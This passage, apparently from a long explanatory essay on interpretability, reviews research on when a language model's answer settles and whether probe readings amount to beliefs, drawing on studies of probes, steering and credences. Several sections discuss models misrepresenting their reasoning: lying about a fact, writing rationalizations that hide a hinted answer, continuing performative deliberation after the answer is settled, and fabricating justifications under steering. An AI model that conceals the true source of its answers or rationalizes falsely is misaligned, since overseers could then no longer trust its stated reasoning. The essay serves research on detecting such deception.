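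The centroids follow what the model says more closely than what is true. At 90% of depth, centroids built from the models' own answers identified those answers 86% to 94% of the time, while centroids built from the true answers identified the truth 61% to 75% of the time. To check that a centroid was more than the direction for outputting a word, Rana removed the output directions of all 62 names, and readability barely changed. But a plan to say "Argentina" could take another form in the middle layers, and Rana acknowledges that the tests cannot separate such a plan from the answer itself. The tests therefore don't distinguish commitment to a claim's truth from commitment to saying it.

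Information in the prompt can also make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. Rana cites *Overthinking the Truth* by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), which found that false demonstrations, worked examples with wrong answers placed before the question, can override a correct internal answer at a critical layer. A probe before that layer could find the correct answer and a probe after it the wrong one. Giving the wrong answer needn't be a lie, since the model may only be following the pattern of the examples. Rana's near misses suggest that a correct answer can lose even without such examples.

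### The last layers and the next word

In the last few layers, the readout changes from concepts the model is working with to the token it is about to write. In the citrus-fruit experiment, it changed from "orange" to "edly", the rest of the word "crookedly", which the model was copying. Gurnee and colleagues place this change at about 92% of the model's depth. There the J-lens suddenly becomes much better at predicting the next token, and its top word is less likely to persist from one position to the next. They call these the "motor" layers, by analogy with the brain's control of movement.

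The dominant word in the last layers may not be the selected answer. When a model is about to begin a reply with "The capital of Australia is", those layers should represent "The", even if the model has already selected a city. In the repeat-or-switch experiment, the model outputs a letter, but the decision behind it is about strategy. Multiple-choice questions appear to work similarly. According to Rana, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that models choose an option by its content before they connect it to its letter, so a late readout of "B" would reveal little to someone who didn't know what option B was.

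The two regimes have no sharp boundary. Gurnee and colleagues chose where to divide them after looking at the results, have no principled definition of a motor representation, and sometimes saw the next token in the middle layers too. The layers of other models may also divide differently. When Nanda and his collaborators compared the layers of Qwen 3.6 27B, they found four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than the three that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

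### Comparison with ignition in the brain

Gurnee and colleagues designed the ambiguous-input experiment to test an idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The theory's neuronal version says that entry into this shared workspace involves ignition. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed it, write that about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity shifts suddenly into a sustained, widespread state that amplifies itself. A weaker stimulus produces local activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can have either result on different trials.

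In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the Anthropic study had not established this kind of competitive, all-or-none entry. They proposed presenting stimuli at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, and asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. After Anthropic added further analyses, they now accept that ambiguity in the early layers quickly gives way to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, though their commentary still has the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They also accept that the model's capacity is limited, but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

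The evidence for competition is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, each was active at 46% of the tokens where the other was, close to the 53% expected if they had no effect on each other. When one was a concept and the other an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, compared with an expected 29%. Arithmetic seems to exclude other content in a way that thinking of a concept does not. Two rival answers could presumably stay active together for some time.

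The ambiguous-input result also differs from the brain's behaviour at threshold, because the brain can respond to one stimulus in two ways, whereas a model's activations are essentially the same each time it processes the same input. The two clusters that Gurnee and colleagues found came from different sentences and country pairs. If each sentence had its own sharp threshold, the clusters would appear without any randomness in the model's runs.

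Self-amplification also complicates the comparison with ignition, because in the brain it relies on loops of activity and a forward pass has none. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could partly take the place of time. In another commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that nobody yet has a mechanistic account of how information enters the supposed workspace. Without one, the comparison can't explain why one answer is selected over another.

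### How the choice of layer changes a probe's meaning

Suppose a researcher trains a knowledge probe at several layers, on questions the model answers honestly and correctly, and keeps the layer with the best score. As in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the probe could be tracking the answer the model gives instead of the true one. A probe at a late layer, where the given answer is easy to read, could therefore score very well and then miss a lie.

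Reading an earlier layer might avoid this problem, but Canberra may rank first there only temporarily, before another answer replaces it. Comparing the two layers doesn't show whether the model is lying, because a near miss or a false demonstration would be expected to change the top answer from Canberra to Sydney, and a lie might too. The top word at a middle layer may also be an intermediate step. In the previous section's arithmetic example, 21 reached the top at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

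Using the same relative depth in every model doesn't solve the problem either. A probe 60% of the way through the layers would read Llama-3.1-8B after the jump that Rana found, but Qwen2.5-7B before it. Moving the activation towards another answer at that depth can make Llama give that answer, but this almost never works in Qwen. A probe that found "Canberra" at that depth in Qwen would therefore be reading a part of the activation with little influence on which city the model names.

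## When an answer becomes settled during written reasoning

The selection described so far takes place within a single forward pass. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token takes another pass, so the leading answer can change many times. An answer is settled once it is the leading answer and remains so until the model states it. A probe that reads an answer before then may pick up one that the model later drops.

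### A definition based on the model's own probabilities

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define the moment of settling without using a probe. They take questions with two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and a phrase that would state each one, such as "Verdict: yes". At any point in the reasoning, they compute the probability that the model would write this phrase next. The continuation score S is the logarithm of that probability, summed over the phrase's tokens y₁ to y_T:

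S(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1))

Every term also depends on the text so far. If several phrases express the same answer, their probabilities are added before taking the logarithm. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

Applying the sigmoid function σ to δ gives the probability of "yes" if the model had to choose between the two phrases. Partway through the reasoning, both phrases may be very unlikely because the model is about to write another line of arithmetic. If their probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0001, δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and σ(δ) is 0.75. The measure therefore compares the answers with each other and ignores how likely the model is to answer at that point.

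The answer's onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can read the answer. Let a* be the final answer and a_t the answer that δ favours at token t. Zhang and colleagues then define the commitment time as

τ_commit = min { t < τ_onset : a_t = a*, |δ_t| ≥ γ, and a_s = a* for every s from t until τ_onset }

The threshold γ is 2 in the main experiments, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The lead is the number of tokens between settling and onset, τ_onset − τ_commit.

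Suppose a model's verdict, "yes", becomes readable at token 9, and δ takes these invented values before it:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

At token 2, δ crosses the threshold in favour of the eventual answer, "yes". This doesn't count as settling, because "no" moves ahead at token 4. "Yes" is ahead again at token 5, but by less than the threshold. Token 6 meets all the conditions, so the lead is 9 − 6 = 3 tokens. Although δ dips to 1.7 at token 7, the answer still counts as settled at token 6, because the definition only requires "yes" to stay ahead after that, not to stay above the threshold.

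The definition can only be applied in retrospect. Someone watching at token 2 would see a probability of 0.91 and could not know that it was about to fall. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect settlement as it happens with a simple rule that stopped at the first δ of at least 2 in size with the same sign as the last few. On their questions about even and odd sums, the answer δ favoured then was the model's eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Rules tuned on other responses in the same format reached 90% to 100%, so settlement can be detected during reasoning in a controlled setting.

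The score δ measures how probable both answers are at each point in the reasoning. This avoids a problem with the more obvious test, which is to stop the model partway, let it continue, and see whether it reaches the same answer. With greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, it would write the same text again from any stopping point, even one before the first word of reasoning. Its answer would therefore appear to have been settled all along.

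### How early answers settle in a simple task

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 352 questions. Most asked whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. Other versions changed the wording or the answer words, or asked whether one sum was larger than another. A stricter replication used templates that the text-matching program could always read.

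| Question | Mean onset, in tokens | Mean lead | Mean lead in the stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, new wording | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, new answer words | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The answer settled before the verdict in every version, but for even and odd sums the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, and a few long leads raised the averages. By a rough count, 9 or 10 tokens is the distance from the total to the verdict, and anyone who can see the total can tell whether it is even. The leads of about four tokens in the replication are close to the distance from the word "even" to the verdict. The model may therefore have settled on its answer at about the point where a reader could have worked it out.

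On the comparison questions that the model answered correctly, by contrast, the median lead was 36 tokens, so the answer had often settled almost as soon as the model began to write. This may be because you can often see which of two sums is larger without calculating either.

These questions also show that δ follows the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is true. The model got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in eight of these the wrong answer settled early, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. On average, δ changed sign 5.5 times in those eight responses and 0.7 times in the correct ones, so the two possible answers seem to have been more closely matched before a wrong one settled.

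Zhang and colleagues avoid calling δ a belief. It depends on the phrases chosen to express each answer, and scoring the bare word "yes" instead of the full verdict line changed the favoured answer in up to 11% of cases.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In larger models, the timing depends heavily on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models trained to reason at length, on multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer with three methods. A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. Forced answering used a short prompt to make the model choose a letter immediately. A monitor, which was a separate language model, read only the text and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

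On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all the methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

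Reasoning is called performative when the model keeps deliberating in its text although its answer is already clear from its activations. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to MMLU-Redux questions, a probe of those activations gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. Ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% would have cut the tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy, so the remaining text rarely affected the answer.

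But high confidence partway through doesn't guarantee that an answer has settled. In one question, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. This is a real case of the early crossing in the invented example. The probe learned to predict the letter of the model's final answer, so its output is better understood as a forecast of that answer than as the model's belief, which is what Boppana and colleagues call it.

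Reversals of this kind are common on harder problems. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three open reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning, using only problems that the models got wrong without reasoning. A single sentence usually produced most of the rise in confidence, and the final answer rarely changed afterwards. That sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through for GPT-OSS 20B. In a good proportion of responses, the model would have given a different answer before that sentence, with fairly high confidence (0.69 on average for GPT-OSS 20B on mathematics problems). These temporary answers tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again, which suggests they were real candidates and not noise.

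To check whether the text after the decisive sentence mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to that sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, so heavier corruption of the later text could still alter the answer. They also note that forcing an answer is a mild intervention, because it makes the model choose when it might have continued to deliberate.

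Some answers settle only at the end of the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe's probability for the right answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can abstain from acting. Through three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than the text alone, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, but its AUROC reached 0.976 at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step and found that its answer was available early less than 5% of the time.

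Probes can predict some answers before the written reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning in five small models. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On logical deduction, where several of the models needed written reasoning to do well, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88. These results suggest that an answer tends to settle once the model has done enough computation to produce it. For a familiar fact, this can happen while the model processes the prompt, but a long count has to be worked out in writing.

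### What a probe reads during reasoning

Since δ is defined without a probe, it can be used to judge one. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict δ from the activation at a middle layer. Within one version of the even-or-odd task, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. When they tested the probes on a wording left out of training, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. Training on all the versions together restored it to above 0.9. The information was thus present under every wording, but in directions that depended on the wording, so a probe validated with one prompt may not work with another.

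A further problem is that reasoning text names answers the model later rejects. Just before the model names one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next answer the model would mention and for its final answer. They applied both at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option in a synthetic puzzle. The probes identified the upcoming mention 97% of the time and the final answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activation before one mention with the activation before another. The next option named changed accordingly in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%.

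Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions, using a probe that could use all of the preceding text. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, the final-answer probe, like δ, followed what the model was going to say. It gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

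If a model reasoning about Australia's capital writes "It could be Canberra, but", a probe applied just before "Canberra" might detect only the word the model is about to write. An investigator could mistake that word for an answer the model had reached and then concealed.

### Steering before and after an answer settles

If an answer has settled, it should be harder to change. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this on Llama-3.2 3B. At each token t of a response, they substituted other likely tokens, sampled many completions from each, and recorded the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probability of each path gives the outcome distribution o_t, the chance of each final answer from token t. Unlike a greedy rollout, this method samples paths the original response didn't take, so it can show whether other answers remain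 possible.

In one problem, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, then wrote that it would calculate "the loss". At the word "loss", the outcome distribution shifted sharply from a 3% profit to a 3% loss, which became its answer. Zur and colleagues tried steering the model towards the right answer by adding a direction to its activations from a chosen token onward. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across token positions, steering tended to work better where the model was more likely to give the right answer without it (R = 0.57 on logarithmic scales), although the experiment covered only four questions.

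A linear probe trained to predict the outcome distribution directly from Llama's own activations had an error of 0.11, measured as a divergence where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.19 using the activations of another model reading the same text, and 0.85 when always predicting the most common answer. Most of the predictable information was therefore in the text, and Llama's activations added a little more. This result comes from ten questions.

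Evidence on steering the answer itself is mixed. Zhang and colleagues could move δ in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, compared with a typical distance of about 2.58 to the other answer. None of the model's final answers changed in a small test. Cox and colleagues often changed answers by steering along the direction their probes had found before the reasoning, but had little success with a model trained to reason. They steered at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so some of the effect may have come from steering the final word directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed models' decisions about whether to use a tool in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark.

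In both studies, the written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model steered by Cox and colleagues wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new verdict on a sentence about him. In other cases, the reasoning remained correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents a general concept that determines the answer, such as "implausible", rather than "my answer is A".

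### Predicting whether the answer will be right

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations as it solved mathematics problems, to predict whether its answers would be correct. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. David suggests that the model assesses its own chances of success almost immediately.

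The difficulty of the question could explain much of this. Half of the problems were from an easy group, and the model solved 85% of them. The other half were from a hard group, and it solved 32%. Knowing only which group a problem belonged to would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detected something beyond group membership. That could still be difficulty, which also varies within each group.

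Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied stricter controls to a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. In an earlier test on logic puzzles, the probe read all the text before the final-answer line. That text already contained the correct conclusion in 56% of responses, so the probe could have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. Kirin then limited the probe to the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already given an answer. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

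A second set of puzzles included controls for difficulty. A baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof it required, scored 0.681, and the probe alone scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, too small an improvement to be statistically clear. Kirin also compared correct and incorrect responses to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe ranked the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs. It succeeded mostly in pairs where the model gave the wrong answer sooner, so it may have been detecting how early the model answered. A simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens did equally well.

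Even a perfect predictor of correctness wouldn't show that a model had settled on an answer. The model might be likely to succeed because it has begun a sound calculation, without yet favouring any particular result.

### Why a lie also settles

An answer is settled when the model is committed to saying it. In the Canberra example, let δ be S(Canberra) − S(Sydney). If the model is determined to lie, the false answer is settled, and δ will be strongly negative well before the model writes "Sydney". The same is true if the model mistakenly thinks that Sydney is the capital, or if it is playing a badly informed tourist.

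The measure can help test the remaining explanation, a fault in converting the internal state into output. If δ still favoured Canberra immediately before the model wrote "Sydney", the false answer never settled, and random sampling is a plausible cause. This would count against a planned lie, but it wouldn't show that the model believed the capital was Canberra, since belief requires more than a settled answer.

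The timing of settlement is weak evidence of dishonesty. Answers to easy recall questions often settle at the start, and a model that continues to deliberate in its text need not be trying to mislead anyone. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards these models for reaching the right answer, so it does little to encourage them to reveal early that they have found it. Written reasoning is more suspicious when it omits what produced the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies models that justify an answer hinted at in the prompt without acknowledging the hint, and suggests that they may adopt that answer before they begin to reason. Such an explanation misrepresents where the answer came from, but the model could still believe the answer.

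To identify a lie about Australia's capital, an investigator would need evidence that the model believed the capital was Canberra while it was settled on answering "Sydney". The score δ does not provide that evidence, because it compares only how likely the model is to name each city.

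## What it would take for an internal state to be a belief

A model that is about to answer "Sydney" may believe that Australia's capital is Canberra, believe that it is Sydney, or have no definite belief. On the working definition, a belief represents a claim as true, persists across contexts and guides what the model does. Philosophers describe human belief in similar terms, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

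Many philosophers hold that a person believes P when she has a representation of P that plays a belief-like role in her thinking, meaning that she can use it in relevant inferences and rely on it when deciding how to get what she wants. On this view, merely having the representation is not enough for belief, so the five-line argument has a gap between representing P and holding P true.

Dispositionalists instead identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, such as agreeing with P, being surprised if P turns out to be false, and relying on P when making plans. A standard objection is that people can hide their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can reply that she would speak up if the political climate changed. On either account, a probe's reading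 at one layer and one moment cannot establish a belief by itself, because it shows neither the representation's role nor the wider pattern of behaviour.

### Attitudes that resemble belief

A person can have the claim "Canberra is the capital" in mind without believing it. She may entertain it, as a quiz contestant does when she reads it among four options. She may suppose it to see what follows, for instance that parliament would meet in Canberra. A model told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript is Python is likewise being asked to suppose something.

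Acceptance is harder to tell apart from belief, because it guides action. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The person need not believe the claim, but she is not merely supposing it or pretending. For example, a lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted while preparing the defence, but decline to do so when a friend asks her opinion. Similarly, a model whose system prompt contains a shop's price list will use those prices in its answers and calculations. It may behave exactly as if it believed them within that conversation, and the difference should appear when the purpose for accepting them no longer applies.

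A guess is an answer that someone gives without much confidence because the situation calls for one. If a user demands a one-word reply, "Sydney" may be a guess, and a wrong guess is not a lie.

Even a sincere statement may not express a settled belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes a person who sincerely affirms that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. In his view, her judgement at that moment diverges from her standing dispositions, and she is somewhere between believing the claim and not believing it. A model can also be disposed to say something without believing it, like the earlier model that learned "the sky is green" as a reflex. The J-lens and the log-odds δ both measure dispositions to say words, so neither can rule this out.

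### Whether understanding a claim involves believing it

All of this assumes that a mind can consider a claim before deciding whether to believe it. In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2014) calls this the Cartesian theory and argues that it is probably false of people. On this theory, a person first considers a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgement. Accepting and rejecting would use the same mental processes, so tiredness or distraction should affect both in similar ways.

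Mandelbaum defends a Spinozan theory, which developed from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's work in the early 1990s. On this theory, thinking of a claim makes a person believe it, automatically and without effort. Rejecting the claim happens afterwards, through a different system, and takes effort. A distracted person should therefore form beliefs as easily as ever but find it harder to reject them. Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree. Roughly, thinking of a claim raises a person's confidence in it to a level that would generally affect her behaviour, given suitable desires.

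If models worked this way, an active candidate would be much closer to a belief than it looks. A model that represented "Canberra is the capital" would believe it, at least briefly. But psychologists and other theorists have disputed the theory for decades, as Steinberg notes in writing on Spinoza's moral psychology. There are also several reasons not to apply it to models.

One reply is that the automatic state may be a provisional acceptance and not a belief. Mandelbaum uses "acceptance" and "belief" interchangeably and recognises that this is controversial. The distinction matters because an accepted claim can stop guiding action when the context changes, whereas a belief should continue to guide it.

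Another reply is that the theory applies to claims, meaning things that can be true or false. The word "Canberra" alone is neither, and a lens that finds it doesn't show which claim it belongs to.

The theory also concerns human mental architecture, and language models may be different. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements in Qwen3-8B's system prompt and used a J-lens to count words such as "false" and "incorrect" in its middle layers. The count was much higher than with no statement in the prompt, and the results were similar when the model was only reading. The model thus seems to have registered the statements as false without having to write anything. The experiment doesn't rule out the Spinozan explanation that the model first accepted the statements, in earlier layers, and then quickly rejected them.

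Even if the theory were true of models, we still could not infer from a probe's reading that a model had lied. A model that considered both Canberra and Sydney would briefly believe that each was the capital. If it then rejected Canberra and answered "Sydney", it would have made an honest mistake, because by then it would no longer believe that Canberra was the capital.

### Four standards for a belief representation

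*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they think the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on models. An economist can find out whether someone thinks P or Q is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money.

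Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about questions whose answers the model should know, because true beliefs ought to help explain why models perform so well. But a researcher can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Accuracy alone can't show whether the representation tracks truth or one of these other properties.

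Coherence requires the represented beliefs to be logically consistent or, if they come in degrees, to obey the rules of probability. Rephrasing a claim should not change its score, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should score the same. The representation should also extend to combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to 1. Some probes do badly on coherence. In Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments, one type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy to 40–60% once the test included negated sentences.

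Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for every topic would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a topic where the answer was unknown.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation has passed one test of use. In general, it is hard to predict which result would indicate use, because that depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that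 is trying to deceive as much as one trying to inform.

They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. The working definition requires stability, because otherwise a claim that a model accepted for a single conversation might count as a belief.

The following table applies the four standards to states that a probe might be reading when a model answers a question about Australia's capital.

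| Standard | Active candidate | Settled answer | Persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mixed, since right and wrong answers can be active together | Matches the accuracy of the model's replies | Depends on what the character knows |
| Coherence | Weak, since a claim and its denial can activate the same word | Partial, since the wording of the verdict can affect it | Possibly strong within the role |
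| Uniformity | One lens covers many topics, but it reads words and not truth | Weak for probes trained on a single wording | Unlikely to extend beyond the role |
| Use | Sometimes affects the reply, sometimes not | Predicts the reply, with other uses untested | Guides the character's replies, often little else |

Active candidates do worst on coherence, since "Canberra" and "Sydney" can both be active even though they can't both be the capital. They sometimes pass a test of use, as in the swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby". But early "France" activity helped a model avoid saying "France", which we wouldn't expect from a belief that France is the right answer.

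A settled answer looks more like a belief because it is stable and closely linked to what the model says. However, that link isn't enough to make it a belief, which should also affect the model's answers to related questions. If a model believes that Australia's capital is Canberra, this should affect its answers about where parliament meets or where to send a letter to a government ministry. The score δ doesn't measure these effects.

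A persona's answer can be inaccurate and still be coherent. A badly informed tourist who thinks Sydney is the capital would also expect to find parliament there, and a model playing the part well would say so. How the model responds to a challenge is more revealing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. They had it assert false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the figure would also have accepted. The model often backed down while still speaking in character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role.

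### Weighted candidates as degrees of belief

A good objection to this contrast between candidates and beliefs is that the weights in the Canberra example (0.5 for Canberra, 0.4 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne) may be the model's credences. Credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, which philosophers use to describe people's uncertainty. If the weights are credences, an active candidate is a belief of a certain strength, and it makes no sense to ask whether the model "merely considered" Canberra.

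If this is right, it weakens the five-line argument in another way. A model with credence 0.5 in Canberra doesn't believe that Canberra is the capital, because it gives equal credence to the claim being false. If its credence in Sydney is 0.4, answering "Sydney" is less likely to be correct by its own credences, but the answer doesn't contradict any firm belief.

Weights aren't necessarily credences, though. The J-lens readout also ranked several sports when Claude had to name one, but any sport was a correct answer, so there was no fact for Claude to be unsure about. To count as credences, the weights must behave like degrees of belief about the world, and we can work out what that would involve for the capital.

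The model's credences should be coherent. If its credence is 0.5 that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 0.4 that it is Sydney, then its credence should be 0.5 that the capital is not Canberra and 0.9 that it is one of the two, however the question is worded.

They should also respond properly to evidence. Suppose the model reads a guidebook that is right nine times in ten on such matters, and the book states that the capital is not Sydney. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the probability of that statement if the city were the capital, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

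| City | Credence before | Probability of the statement | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.776 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |

The probability of Sydney falls sharply, while Canberra remains five times as probable as Melbourne. Mere activation might well rise instead, since the words "the capital is not Sydney" mention Sydney.

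Finally, credences should affect choices. Suppose a bet wins r points if a city is the capital and loses one point if it isn't. At credence p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). At r = 2, the threshold is 33%, so the model should bet on Canberra or Sydney but not on Melbourne. At r = 19, the threshold is 5%, so it should bet on Melbourne too. Credences should also affect whether the model answers at all. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, answering "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the model should decline to answer. After the model reads the guidebook, the expected score rises to about 0.33, so it should answer.

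Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' choices fit together in this way. They used questions with two possible answers in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases per area, they put 16 separate prompts to the model, which asked for probabilities, practical decisions or bets. They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

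log-odds of choosing yes = α + β · log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

α and β are constants for a given prompt, while z varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to choose either option when z = σ(−α/β). With β = 1 and α = 0.69, for example, this happens at z = 0.33, the correct threshold for the bet with r = 2.

The researchers inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the cases well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. Weaker models were less consistent and often acted only at a higher z when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

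These results are strong evidence that capable models act as if they had degrees of belief. They also weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's case against bets, since models' choices in imaginary bets were informative even though nobody paid them. But Smolin and Wilder inferred z from outputs and did not examine activations, so their study does not link z to the weights at a middle layer. The objection therefore succeeds for models but remains unproved for active candidates. The weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 could be credences, but an investigator would have to show that they predict the model's bets and change correctly with evidence.

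### How deeply models hold implanted facts

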